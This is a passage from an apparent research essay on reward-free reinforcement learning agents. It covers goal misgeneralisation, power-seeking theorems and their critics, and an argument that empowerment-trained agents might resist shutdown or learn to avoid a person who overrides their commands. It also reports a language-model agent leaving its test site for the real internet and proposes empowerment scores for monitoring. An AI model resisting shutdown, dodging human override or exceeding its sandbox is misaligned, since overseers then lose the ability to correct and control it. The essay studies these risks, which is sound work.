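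Langosco and colleagues trained all their agents on rewards, so applying their result to agents trained on commands takes some inference. Relabelling should give contrastive agents some protection, because every place the ant passes through can serve as a goal for its earlier actions, which is like moving the coin in nearly every level. The danger remains when two features of the goal always occur together. Suppose a camera image specifies the goal, and in every training episode the robot's arm finishes next to the block. The agent could then learn to match the arm's position and ignore the block. Langosco and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line was offered a yellow gem and a red line and went for the gem 89% of the time.

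Contrastive agents also use a proxy for the goal, the similarity reward, which can lead them to detour to states that resemble the goal. Unlike the CoinRun agent's error, this one appears during training, and further training tends to correct it, but any errors left when training stops will remain.

More varied training can help, but designers don't always know what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that trains agents more often on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. A level where the coin is in an unusual place has high regret for an agent that runs to the end, so the agent would train on it more often. In grid worlds, agents trained this way were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than agents trained on randomly varied levels.

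Empowerment and curiosity agents can also learn proxy goals, even though they receive no commands to misinterpret. A simulated ant trained to seek control in an open arena may learn only to walk to the middle. A curious agent seeks what it has not yet learned, so its goal changes as it learns, and its policy has to keep adapting. If the designer freezes the policy, the agent will keep heading for whatever was new when training stopped.

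### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and open options, because these are useful for almost any goal. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee or sort parcels if it is switched off, and it can do both better with a charged battery.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with two benches and stay at whichever it prefers. Only the long-run average reward counts. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to being off and to the two benches. Being off is best in two, and entering the room is best in the other four. With ten benches and eleven different rewards, being off is best in only one-eleventh of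 the arrangements.

They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible rewards, of how well the agent could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the discounted total reward from state *s* under the best policy for the reward *R*. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. A bench from which the agent can move to the other bench has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

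The theorem depends on a symmetry in the environment. Some swap of labels between pairs of states must turn every future available after one action into a future available after the other. The bench example meets this condition because swapping "off" with either bench turns the switched-off agent's only future into one that is also available in the room. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to satisfy if it must hold for every discount factor. It is much easier to satisfy when only the long-run average counts, because the proof then needs to compare only the patterns that the agent can settle into. In such environments, the best policies for most rewards avoid shutdown.

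In the theorem, "most" means that if any given reward is shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least half of the shuffled versions that favour one side favour the side with more options. This doesn't measure how likely a designer is to choose any of them. The theorem assumes a finite environment and an optimal policy, although Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to apply more widely.

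The result is nearly obvious for an agent that pursues commanded states, because its reward is 1 at a single state and shuffling this reward among the states just produces the other possible commands. If the states are ten benches and an off state, ten of the eleven commands require the agent to stay on. But an ant commanded to go to a nearby cell has no use for extra resources unless they help it get there or stay there.

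### Objections to the theorem

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help most people with their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. Thorstad argues that the theorem doesn't establish the third claim, and that counting shuffled rewards reveals little about any particular agent. Shuffling the values of a person who helps an old lady across the street could produce values that favour robbing her, but that doesn't make it a matter of luck that the person helps.

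These objections don't all apply equally well to reward-free agents. The shuffled rewards of a commanded agent are real possibilities, because someone could enter any of those commands. Unlike a person, an ant also isn't restrained by concern for others. But it can't do much harm, and the theorem doesn't imply otherwise.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most rewards favour entering it. Designers could then get an agent out of the way by offering it Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead treat all of Dreamland as one dull state, then the number of options doesn't predict much about shutdown either.

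An empowerment agent might choose Dreamland because its objective counts the states it can control, however dull they are. The ant that hardly moved did something similar with its joints, since small changes of posture were enough to identify its skills.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence. Tarsney shows, in a more general setting, that power is useful for most randomly generated goals, but that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are five possible outcomes. One option lets the agent choose between two of them with certainty. Another lets it aim for any of the other three, with a 77% chance of hitting the target and an 11.5% chance of landing on each of the remaining two. If only one of the five outcomes has any value, the second option is better on average, by 0.46 to 0.40. If all but one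 have full value, the first is better, by 1 to 0.93. Without knowing the agent's goals, an observer can't tell which option it will take. Tarsney argues that predictions are easier when one option offers something close to absolute power, because that option includes nearly everything the others offer.

### When control is the goal itself

Training can accidentally teach an agent to pursue something for its own sake that was only useful for earning reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it needed keys to open chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a grid where monsters were nearly always present, so picking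 up shields was useful. In longer episodes, the agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result.

Empowerment training does something similar on purpose, with a means much more general than keys or shields. This suggests an argument that it is dangerous:

1. Empowerment training rewards an agent for being in states where it has more control.
2. A capable agent trained this way will pursue control for its own sake.
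3. Being switched off ends the agent's control.
4. Nothing in the objective refers to human interests.
5. So a capable empowerment agent will resist being switched off, and will take control from people when that increases its own.

The first premise is true of agents that maximise potential empowerment, but not of most skill-learning methods, which never train an agent to seek empowered states. The second premise is less certain. In the experiments of Ji and colleagues, some agents with high estimated empowerment barely moved, and the agents that played Craftax-Classic may have gained much of their skill from a reward for exploration.

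The third premise follows from the seeking policy's objective, which is the discounted sum of empowerment over time. An agent that is off has no empowerment. With γ = 0.99, an agent that keeps 2 bits of empowerment forever has a discounted total of 200 bits. If someone switches it off after 100 steps, the total is about 127. An agent maximising this sum should therefore prevent the shutdown if it can, unless doing so would lose more empowerment than it saves.

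The fourth premise is true of the formula, but the formula's value still depends on people, because they affect how much control the agent has. Suppose a robot can bring about any of four outcomes, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. If a person switches it off half the time before it finishes, whatever it does, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. In the objective, this person counts as noise. A person who reacts predictably to the robot can instead add to the outcomes it controls, as a pushable box does. The objective therefore favours predictable people, whether or not predictability benefits them.

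Defenders can reply that designers choose which variables count, but this choice doesn't remove an agent's indirect reasons to control other variables. Ji and colleagues stress that control over a variable may have nothing to do with what people value, which is a reason to choose carefully. If only the positions of some blocks count, a robot gains nothing directly from influencing people. However, the Craftax-Classic agents got no credit for control over their health and still fought and dodged zombies, because a dead agent can't change its inventory. Similarly, an agent that earns nothing for controlling its off switch may still have a reason to protect it.

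A second reply is that the agents' horizons are short. In the robot tasks, the simulator reset everything after 400 steps, so this training can't reward a plan that takes longer than one episode. This limits current agents, but designers can lengthen the episodes.

A third reply is that the evidence comes from games and simulated robots. Agents there have gathered materials, made tools and stayed alive without being rewarded for it, although their worlds contained no people and no off switch. The argument therefore gives a good reason to worry about the objective, but the prediction that an agent trained on it would resist shutdown is an inference.

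### The claim about universal agents

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that even an ideal reward-maximising agent seeks control for its own sake. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs too much computation to build. A variant called Self-AIXI replaces the search over future actions with predictions of its own behaviour.

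They write the estimated empowerment of Self-AIXI, simplified here to one step, as

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}=I(A;S')-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*}\Vert\zeta),$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the optimal policy and ζ is the agent's prediction of its own actions. As the agent learns, ζ approaches $\pi^{*}$, so the divergence shrinks to zero and the estimate rises to its maximum. They conclude that a universal agent maximises empowerment, and that it may seek power for this reason as well as to secure future rewards.

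The conclusion doesn't follow, at least if "maximises empowerment" means going where control is greatest. Removing the divergence makes the estimate more accurate without giving the agent any more control. Suppose the agent is rewarded for sitting in the corner of the five-by-five grid. The optimal policy stays there, and the divergence can be zero, even though the agent would have more empowerment in the centre. The paper is purely theoretical, so no experiment supports the stronger reading.

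### Would an agent resist a new command?

An agent may have reason to protect its own goals. Tarsney gives the example of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. If someone changes it to want as few as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so by its current goal it should prevent the change. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent has an incentive to prevent human override whatever objective it has acquired, even if its designers intended a harmless one.

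It is less clear that this applies to an ant with a commanded goal. In most of the ant's tasks, the command stays the same for a whole episode, so the critic never trains on a change and can't learn how to avoid one. The person entering the commands isn't part of the ant's environment either.

The incentive could appear if the environment included that person. Suppose two corridors lead only to the far cell, and ants enter them only when commanded to go there. In the shorter corridor, a person stops half the ants and sends them elsewhere. The longer corridor takes 20 more steps, but nobody interferes. Compared with the short route without interference, and with γ = 0.99, the delay reduces the occupancy of the far cell to about 82%, while the person reduces it to about 50%. A critic trained on these episodes would favour the longer corridor, so the ant would learn to avoid the person.

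The ant doesn't need a concept of its own goal to do this. The effect would be weaker if new commands arrived at random regardless of what the ant did, because it would then gain nothing by avoiding the person. It would also be weaker if ants with many different commands shared the corridors, because the critic isn't told which command each ant was following and would average over all of them.

This example is an inference, but researchers have shown that agents can follow commands that change during an episode. In two of Li and colleagues' tasks, a new goal appears each time the robot reaches the current one. In one illustrated episode, the robot brakes, then takes an S-shaped path between moving obstacles to the new goal. Swaminathan and colleagues changed the waypoint every 25 steps while collecting data. These agents had no way to block a new command, except by never reaching the goal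 in Li and colleagues' tasks, so their compliance doesn't show what they would do if they could block one.

### Harm on the way to the goal

A commanded state doesn't specify what the agent may damage on the way. If a vase stands in the corridor and the command gives only the position of the ant's torso, the ant has no reason to walk round the vase unless the vase blocks its path.

Turner and colleagues suggest that the best policies for most rewards would avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it permanently removes options. This is somewhat reassuring about an agent that doesn't yet know its task, but an agent that already has its command, such as a simulated ant, doesn't need those options.

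Li and colleagues' correction for futures lost to a fall also trains agents to avoid some other kinds of harm. It needs only a one-bit signal for whether a failure, such as a fall or a collision, ended the episode. On a course where a humanoid had to avoid pits, the correction raised its average time at the goal from 8 to 474 steps. Humanoids and ants learned to take detours or slow down to pass safely between pits. The network that predicts the survival mass added about 4% to the number of weights and 3% to the training time.

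The penalty depends strongly on how soon the failure comes. With γ = 0.99, it is about 2.3 for a failure after 10 steps, about 0.46 after 100 steps and less than 0.01 after 500. An agent trained this way has little reason to avoid a distant failure unless the failure also keeps it from its goal.

The signal also covers only harm that ends an episode. In these mazes, touching a wall doesn't count as a failure, so the agents aren't penalised for it. Li and colleagues say their method doesn't directly address harm that doesn't end the episode. A designer could end the episode whenever a vase breaks, but that would require a vase detector, and a broken vase would then count as much as an injured person.

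The correction for failures creates a further risk if people can switch the agent off. If engineers recorded every shutdown as a failure, they would be training the agent to avoid being switched off. Without the correction, contrastive training ignores how much of the future an early end removes, so the agent has little reason to avoid a shutdown just after it reaches its goal. Li and colleagues treat an episode that reaches its time limit as survived, and recording shutdowns the same way should avoid the extra penalty. The agent could still learn to avoid a shutdown before it reaches its goal, because that shutdown would keep the goal out of its recorded future. Li and colleagues did not test any of this.

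### Empowering people instead

An agent that maximises its own control might take control from people. One alternative is to have it maximise their control instead. Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to increase a person's effective empowerment. Such an assistant doesn't have to work out what the person wants. For example, clearing boxes from a corridor helps the person whichever room they are going to. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents became adversaries when they minimised a person's empowerment and were helpful when they maximised it.

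An assistant that used empowerment as its measure would share the measure's weaknesses. Because it counts bits, it might give someone a panel of ten light switches before a working stove. It might also undervalue help that is useful but unreliable.

Another problem is that helping one person may hinder others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in grid worlds with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each moved to a goal, which reappeared elsewhere when they reached it. The assistant could move boxes and was trained only to help the user, so it might clear the user's path by pushing a box into the bystander's.

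They measure the harm to the bystander by comparing the trained assistant, $\pi_A$, with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random:

$$D_B=J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A),$$

where $J_B$ is the discounted sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode. A positive $D_B$ means that the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. This happened in 27% to 96% of randomly generated environments, depending on the conditions. Since any loss counts, these percentages show how often the bystander lost control, not how much.

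Empowerment can detect a loss that simpler measures of side effects miss. Suppose a bystander used to open a door with a switch, but the assistant now opens and closes it on its own schedule. The bystander can still get into the room, so a measure of which places remain reachable may not change. The bystander's empowerment falls because their actions no longer determine when the door opens.

Yang and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for disempowerment, based on actions that help the user but reduce the bystander's future empowerment. For example, if the trained assistant takes 10 more such actions than the reference assistant, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 bits, the loss is at least 3 bits. The bystander ends up worse off if everything else the assistant does restores less than that. The proof is mostly a matter of adding up gains and losses, but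 it shows that the assistant can disempower the bystander without having any aim concerning the bystander.

The assistant's objective made a large difference even with the same layout, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. The simulated people followed fixed policies, whereas a real bystander might complain, move the box back or stay away. A designer could also add the bystander's empowerment, weighted by λ, to the objective, but someone would still have to choose λ and decide who counts as a bystander. Yang and colleagues mention this kind of sum but study an assistant that serves only the user.

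## Evaluating agents that have no reward to report

When an agent learns from a task reward, researchers can report how much reward it earns. For a reward-free agent, they can report the training objective instead, but this can improve while the behaviour stays worthless. For example, if simulated ants start at random places in a maze and immediately fall over, a contrastive critic can reach a low loss by matching each ant to its future almost perfectly, because the ant stays where it fell. A curious agent's reward is high when it finds something new, but also when it keeps failing to learn something old. Empowerment estimates can also mislead, as with the ant that scored highly but hardly moved.

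Without a reward to report, researchers need a score from outside the training objective, and choosing one means deciding what counts as good behaviour. Ji and colleagues judged one version of their ant by its distance from the centre of the arena. This fairly tests whether the ant does what the theory predicts, but an ant that did something more useful in a corner would score badly.

### Choices that act like a reward

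A designer's preferences also affect the results through the game itself. Curious agents score well in many Atari games because the games keep showing new things to players who make progress. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) point out in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* that using the game score to judge an agent that never received it works for linear games such as Super Mario Bros. but may fail in environments where many different tasks are possible.

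Hyperparameters are settings that researchers fix before training, such as the discount factor. If they try twenty settings and keep the one whose agent unlocks the most achievements, the achievement list has influenced the final agent, even though that agent was never rewarded for unlocking them.

Researchers can make the same kind of selection among checkpoints, the copies of a policy saved during training. Suppose a policy has stopped improving and succeeds half the time. A researcher tests ten checkpoints on 100 episodes each and reports the best. Chance typically moves each result by about 5 percentage points, so the best of the ten will average about 58%. Nimonkar and colleagues reported the best win rates during training for their StarCraft teams. Their gap is too large to be explained by selection, though a gap of a few points easily could be.

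One remedy is to choose the settings in one group of environments, test in another, and report the last checkpoint. But the measures also have settings. Matusch and colleagues shrank every game image to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels without tuning those numbers, but they chose the version of information gain that they found more effective.

### Goals held back for the test

For goal-conditioned agents, a natural measure is the success rate on goals that were never commanded during training. Relabelling turns every place the agent passes through into a training goal, so a simulated ant may have practised reaching a cell thousands of times without ever being commanded to go there.

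Many evaluations don't attempt this separation. In the maze experiments of *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026), the program draws training goals uniformly from all valid positions, then tests the agent on a few marked ones. A high score shows that the agent can get around the maze, but not that it can reach somewhere unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues' modified U-maze was a better test of generalisation, because the ants trained only on short trips and then had to make long ones.

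An average over goals can also hide complete failure on one of them. An agent that always reaches nine goals and never reaches the tenth scores 90%, the same as one that reaches each goal nine times out of ten. A success rate does not measure what happens after the agent reaches a goal, so Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues also report time at goal.

### Coverage and achievements

State coverage is the number of distinct states an agent visits, usually after the researcher divides the space into cells. Changing the cell size can reverse the ranking of two agents. With one-metre squares, an ant that walks 20 metres in a straight line crosses 20 squares, while an ant that shuffles inside a single square covers only one. With one-centimetre squares, the walker crosses about 2,000 and the shuffler could visit up to 10,000.

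Some researchers measure the entropy of the visits instead, which is high when an agent spreads its time evenly over many states. Matusch and colleagues calculated it for the images that agents saw in three Atari games and Minecraft. In Minecraft, an agent that acted at random scored highest, because turning the camera at random produces a great variety of images. It scored 16.2, compared with 14.8 for a curious agent trained with random network distillation.

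Coverage is often totalled over all of training, as in the C-TeC experiments. This total measures how much the agent has seen, but not whether the final policy could return to any of it.

Achievement counts don't give credit for aimless activity, because they include only events that someone has listed as important. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses several versions of the count for the survival game Crafter. The mean score is the share of achievements unlocked in an average episode, and the overall score is the share unlocked at least once across all episodes. An agent that unlocked only one of the 22 achievements in each of 22 episodes, a different one each time, would have a mean score of 4.5% and an overall score of 100%. The paper also measures depth, or how far the player got along chains of achievements such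 as collecting wood, building a table and making a pickaxe.

These counts exclude anything that isn't on the list. In Crafter, an agent that places one table gets as much credit as one that surrounds itself with tables to make a shelter.

### Adapting to a reward revealed later

If reward-free training is meant to prepare an agent for unknown tasks, researchers can test this directly by training the agent without a reward, then revealing one and measuring performance after a fixed amount of further training. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) turned this test into a benchmark with twelve tasks in three domains, including a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. The eight reward-free methods tested made progress on the benchmark but did not solve it.

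That changed within a year, when *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported nearly optimal scores from camera images with an agent that learned a model of its environment. The paper also identifies a weakness in the benchmark: the environment hardly changes between the two phases. An agent that has learned how its legs work already has most of what it needs to stand, walk or run. High scores are therefore weak evidence that the agent could adapt to a new environment.

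The result can also depend on how long the agents train with the reward before the researcher compares them. Suppose one agent reaches 80% of an expert's score after 10,000 steps with the reward and never improves, while another reaches 40% by then and 95% after 100,000. The first agent ranks higher at 10,000 steps but lower at 100,000.

No single benchmark has replaced URLB. Keller and colleagues' comparison of 24 intrinsic objectives keeps URLB's two phases but adds more control tasks and the game Craftax-Classic.

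OGBench removes exploration from the test by having agents learn from a fixed set of recordings. Researchers then give the agents goals and measure their success. Since every method learns from the same recordings, a difference in scores can't come from one agent having explored more. But whoever made the recordings did the exploring, so the scores may be a poor guide to how well agents perform when they collect their own data. For example, deeper networks helped contrastive agents that practised in a simulator but mostly didn't help on OGBench.

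### Building with blocks

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) is meant to provide tasks too varied for an agent to have met them all in training. A simulated robot has to build 51 structures out of cubes, and each command lists the target positions of the cubes' centres. One structure is a T made of three cubes, each 4 centimetres wide. If the bottom cube is lined up with the upper two, their centres are exactly above its edges, and the slightest push topples them. Turning the bottom cube by 45 degrees makes the T stable, because the cube then extends 2.8 centimetres to each side of its centre instead of 2. Other structures need counterweights, or scaffolding that the robot must later remove.

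The benchmark has a test for reward-free agents, which explore without seeing any of the target structures and then have to build them on command. Ghugare and colleagues tried four methods with one, two and three cubes. MEGA, which has the agent practise reaching states it has rarely visited, completed both one-cube tasks and made some progress with two cubes. None of the four achieved anything substantial with three cubes.

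Language-model agents got much further, though they had an easier interface with ready-made commands for picking up and placing a cube. Ghugare and colleagues tested GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Agents that wrote notes between attempts succeeded on more than 90% of the easy tasks. The best agent, based on Gemini, solved 2 of the 27 hard tasks, and nearly all the others solved none. These scores come from one run per task and date from March 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best agents can build now.

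The agents often failed because they did not experiment. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach) describes a task with two target positions in mid-air, one above the other. The solution is to stack the cubes and hold both in the gripper. Claude Opus 4.6 instead assumed there was an invisible support, even though a cube it released in its first attempt had ended up on the ground.

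A score on BuilderBench also reflects its designers' view of a proper solution. Holding cubes in the air is correct in that task, but in another, where the robot has to balance cubes over an edge, the designers added an extra target to discourage the agent from simply holding a cube in place. Papers also define success differently. Ghugare and colleagues required every cube to be within 2 centimetres of its target in their reinforcement learning experiments. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* requires each cube's height to be within 1 centimetre, but allows the whole structure to be up to 4 centimetres from its intended position.

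### People and agents in the same game

Another standard for judging exploration is what people do when nobody sets them a task. Matusch and colleagues measured how similar agents were to human players by taking all the images that either had seen and calculating the share that both had seen. They then compared this similarity, and the game's own reward, with three intrinsic measures for 26 combinations of agent and game:

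| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of images | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Entropy and information gain thus predicted human-like play better than the reward did. The evidence is fairly thin, though. One of the seven agents did nothing and came last on every measure, which raises all the correlations. In Montezuma's Revenge, the correlations between the intrinsic measures and the reward ranged from 0 to 0.19. It is also unclear what instructions the human players had received.

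Lidayan and colleagues analysed how 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played a slightly simplified Crafter for up to 20 minutes. The players watched a video explaining the buttons but were not told of any score or aim. For comparison, the researchers trained one agent to seek novelty, another to seek varied states, and a third on a hand-written reward for achievements and health. They trained each agent for a million steps with 13 random seeds and used a random agent as a baseline.

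Adults outperformed both intrinsically motivated agents on all five exploration scores, and the agents needed more than 100 times as much experience to reach similar performance. The agent with the hand-written reward roughly matched adults on the mean achievement score, which is close to what its reward measured. Prior knowledge probably explains part of the human advantage, since about three quarters of the children and half of the adults had played Minecraft and already knew, for example, what a pickaxe was for.

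Among children and adults, players with higher achievement scores tended to have higher entropy and empowerment, but information gain was not consistently related to achievement. The paper plots these correlations but gives no coefficients. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that agents might do best by seeking variety first and control later.

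The correlation comes partly from how the measures are defined. A state in this analysis consists of the object the player is facing, the contents of the inventory and any gain in health, food, water or energy. Making a pickaxe changes the inventory and so opens up new states. Total empowerment is a sum over states, and states the player has never visited add very little to it. A player who unlocks more achievements will therefore tend to score higher on both measures, whatever their motives. Lidayan and colleagues didn't train an agent to maximise empowerment, which would have been a more direct test.

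They also recorded what players said to themselves. Children who stated goals more often, such as "I need meat!", had higher mean achievement scores (correlation 0.8). This was an exploratory result from ten children, and the adults showed no such pattern.

### Scoring language models by their empowerment

Empowerment can also serve as a score for agents trained on other objectives. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures how much information a single action carries about a later state, averaged over the states the agent visits. Its method, EELMA, trains two contrastive critics on records of the agent's behaviour. One predicts the future from the current observation and the action, and the other from the observation alone. If knowing the action doubles the probability of what happened later, that step counts as one bit in the average.

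These agents aren't reward-free, since their developers trained them with rewards and Song and colleagues gave them tasks. But the score doesn't depend on the tasks, so researchers could use it where nobody has defined success. The critics take learned summaries of the text as input, so they can represent "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as the same state.

Song and colleagues' estimates of empowerment had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values in grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi, where empowerment could be calculated directly. When they removed the instruction to reason before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Task performance also fell. On simulated websites, empowerment and reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four domains. The correlation was only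 0.39 when all four domains were pooled, but this was still higher than for simple measures of variety.

The exceptions show how the score can mislead:

- On shopping sites, empowerment was fairly high for every model and didn't predict success. The difficulty may have been in reasoning about prices, not in getting around the site.
- On a copy of Reddit, one model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs. This raised its empowerment and did nothing for its task.
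- In a retail customer-service test, where all the models nearly always failed, the smaller ones invented a variety of invalid commands. Each produced a different error message, which the method counted as control.

The score may be more useful for noticing particular actions. Song and colleagues altered one site so that agents had to find a username and password and log in. Typing valid login details averaged 0.27 bits and typing invalid ones −0.09 bits, although the method was given no information that logging in mattered. A monitor could look for such jumps when an agent gains access to something. But information of this kind can't be negative, so the estimates can be wrong by about a tenth of a bit, which is a large error when a typical score is 0.2 or 0.3.

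### Which reward explains the behaviour?

All these measures describe how well an agent does by somebody's standard. To find out what the agent pursues, researchers can use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from its behaviour to a reward that would explain it. This is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour.

An ant in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, always runs to cell 5 and stays there. This is the best policy if the reward is 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. It is also the best policy if each cell's reward equals its number, which makes cell 4 nearly as good as cell 5. A reward of 0 everywhere fits too, because every policy is then equally good.

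Changing the corridor can separate the first two rewards, but more recordings of the same ant in the same corridor can't. If a wall blocks cell 5, the ant has no reason to prefer any cell under the first reward, while cell 4 is best under the second. A gamble would also separate them. Suppose the ant can either settle in cell 4 for good or go through a door that leads permanently to cell 5 with a probability of 60% and to cell 1 otherwise. The door has the higher expected reward per step under the first reward (0.6 against 0), while cell 4 has the higher under the second (4 against 3.4).

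Some ambiguity survives any such change. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and define a new reward for moving from *s* to $s'$:

$$R'(s,s')=R(s,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

In the ant's discounted sum of rewards, each $\Phi$ cancels with the one from the next step, except for $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same wherever the walls are. This ambiguity is harmless when predicting behaviour, since $R$ and $R'$ always give the same predictions.

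Formal measures such as MEG can score how well each candidate goal predicts an agent's actions, but they can't distinguish between two goals that predict the same actions. To tell them apart, researchers have to devise an environment where the predictions differ, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in CoinRun.

Researchers can also change the agent instead of its surroundings. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of floor the goal's representation, their agent made detours through it, which is evidence that similarity to the goal steers the agent. Such experiments need a control, because almost any disturbance inside a network can alter behaviour. In their Sokoban study, Bush and colleagues used random changes of a similar size as the control.

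### Three tests for a maze agent

Suppose an ant with a camera starts each episode in the middle of a cross-shaped maze. In every training episode, the command was the coordinates of the east cell, and a green tile marked that cell. The ant's network has no memory. In 100 test episodes, the ant reaches the east cell 90 times.

There are at least three explanations. The ant may go to the commanded coordinates, go to the green tile, or go east out of habit. They all predict the 90%, but they make different predictions in three further tests:

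| Test | Follows the command | Follows the tile | Habit of going east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the goal: command and tile both west | West | West | East |
| Add a decoy: command west, tile north | West | North | East |
| Withdraw the command: no tile | Stops | No clear prediction | East |

**Moving the goal.** If the ant reaches the west cell about 90 times in 100, it isn't just going east out of habit, but it could still be following either the command or the tile. A score of 82 would mean much the same, because chance could easily produce a difference of 8 points between two sets of 100 episodes. If the ant goes east again, the original 90% came from habit and isn't evidence of obedience. If it falls over or gets stuck, it may be trying to go west but unable to. The researcher can check by starting it close to the west cell.

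Suppose a researcher commands an ant to go west and places a decoy tile to the north. An ant that goes west is following the command, and one that goes north is following the tile. An ant that visits the tile and then goes west is responding to both, much like the agent that made detours through the patch. The researcher should repeat the test with a grey tile, in case the ant approaches any unfamiliar object, and with the positions swapped, in case it prefers north.

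**Withdrawing the command.** The ant's network always needs a goal, so the researcher withdraws the command by waiting until the ant is halfway along the west arm, then setting the goal to the spot where it already is. An ant that stops there was moving because of the command. An ant that carries on to the west end has probably learned to follow corridors to the end, since it has no memory of its old task and can't be finishing it. An ant that turns round and goes to the east cell comes closest, in this experiment, to showing a goal of its own. An ant that wanders about may just be bad at standing still, so the researcher should compare its wandering with how well it stays at a goal it has reached on command.

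A few episodes are enough to distinguish between two explanations whose predictions clearly differ. Suppose in the decoy test an ant following the command would end in the west 90% of the time and in the north 2%, with the figures reversed for an ant following the tile. A single episode that ends in the west then favours the first explanation by 45 to 1. But a hundred episodes in one layout show only what the ant does in that layout, so ten episodes in each of ten layouts would be more informative.

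The tests can rule out only the explanations that somebody thought of. An ant that passes all three might still follow the command only when the goal is the end of a corridor. To find out, the researcher would have to command it to go to a cell halfway along a corridor.
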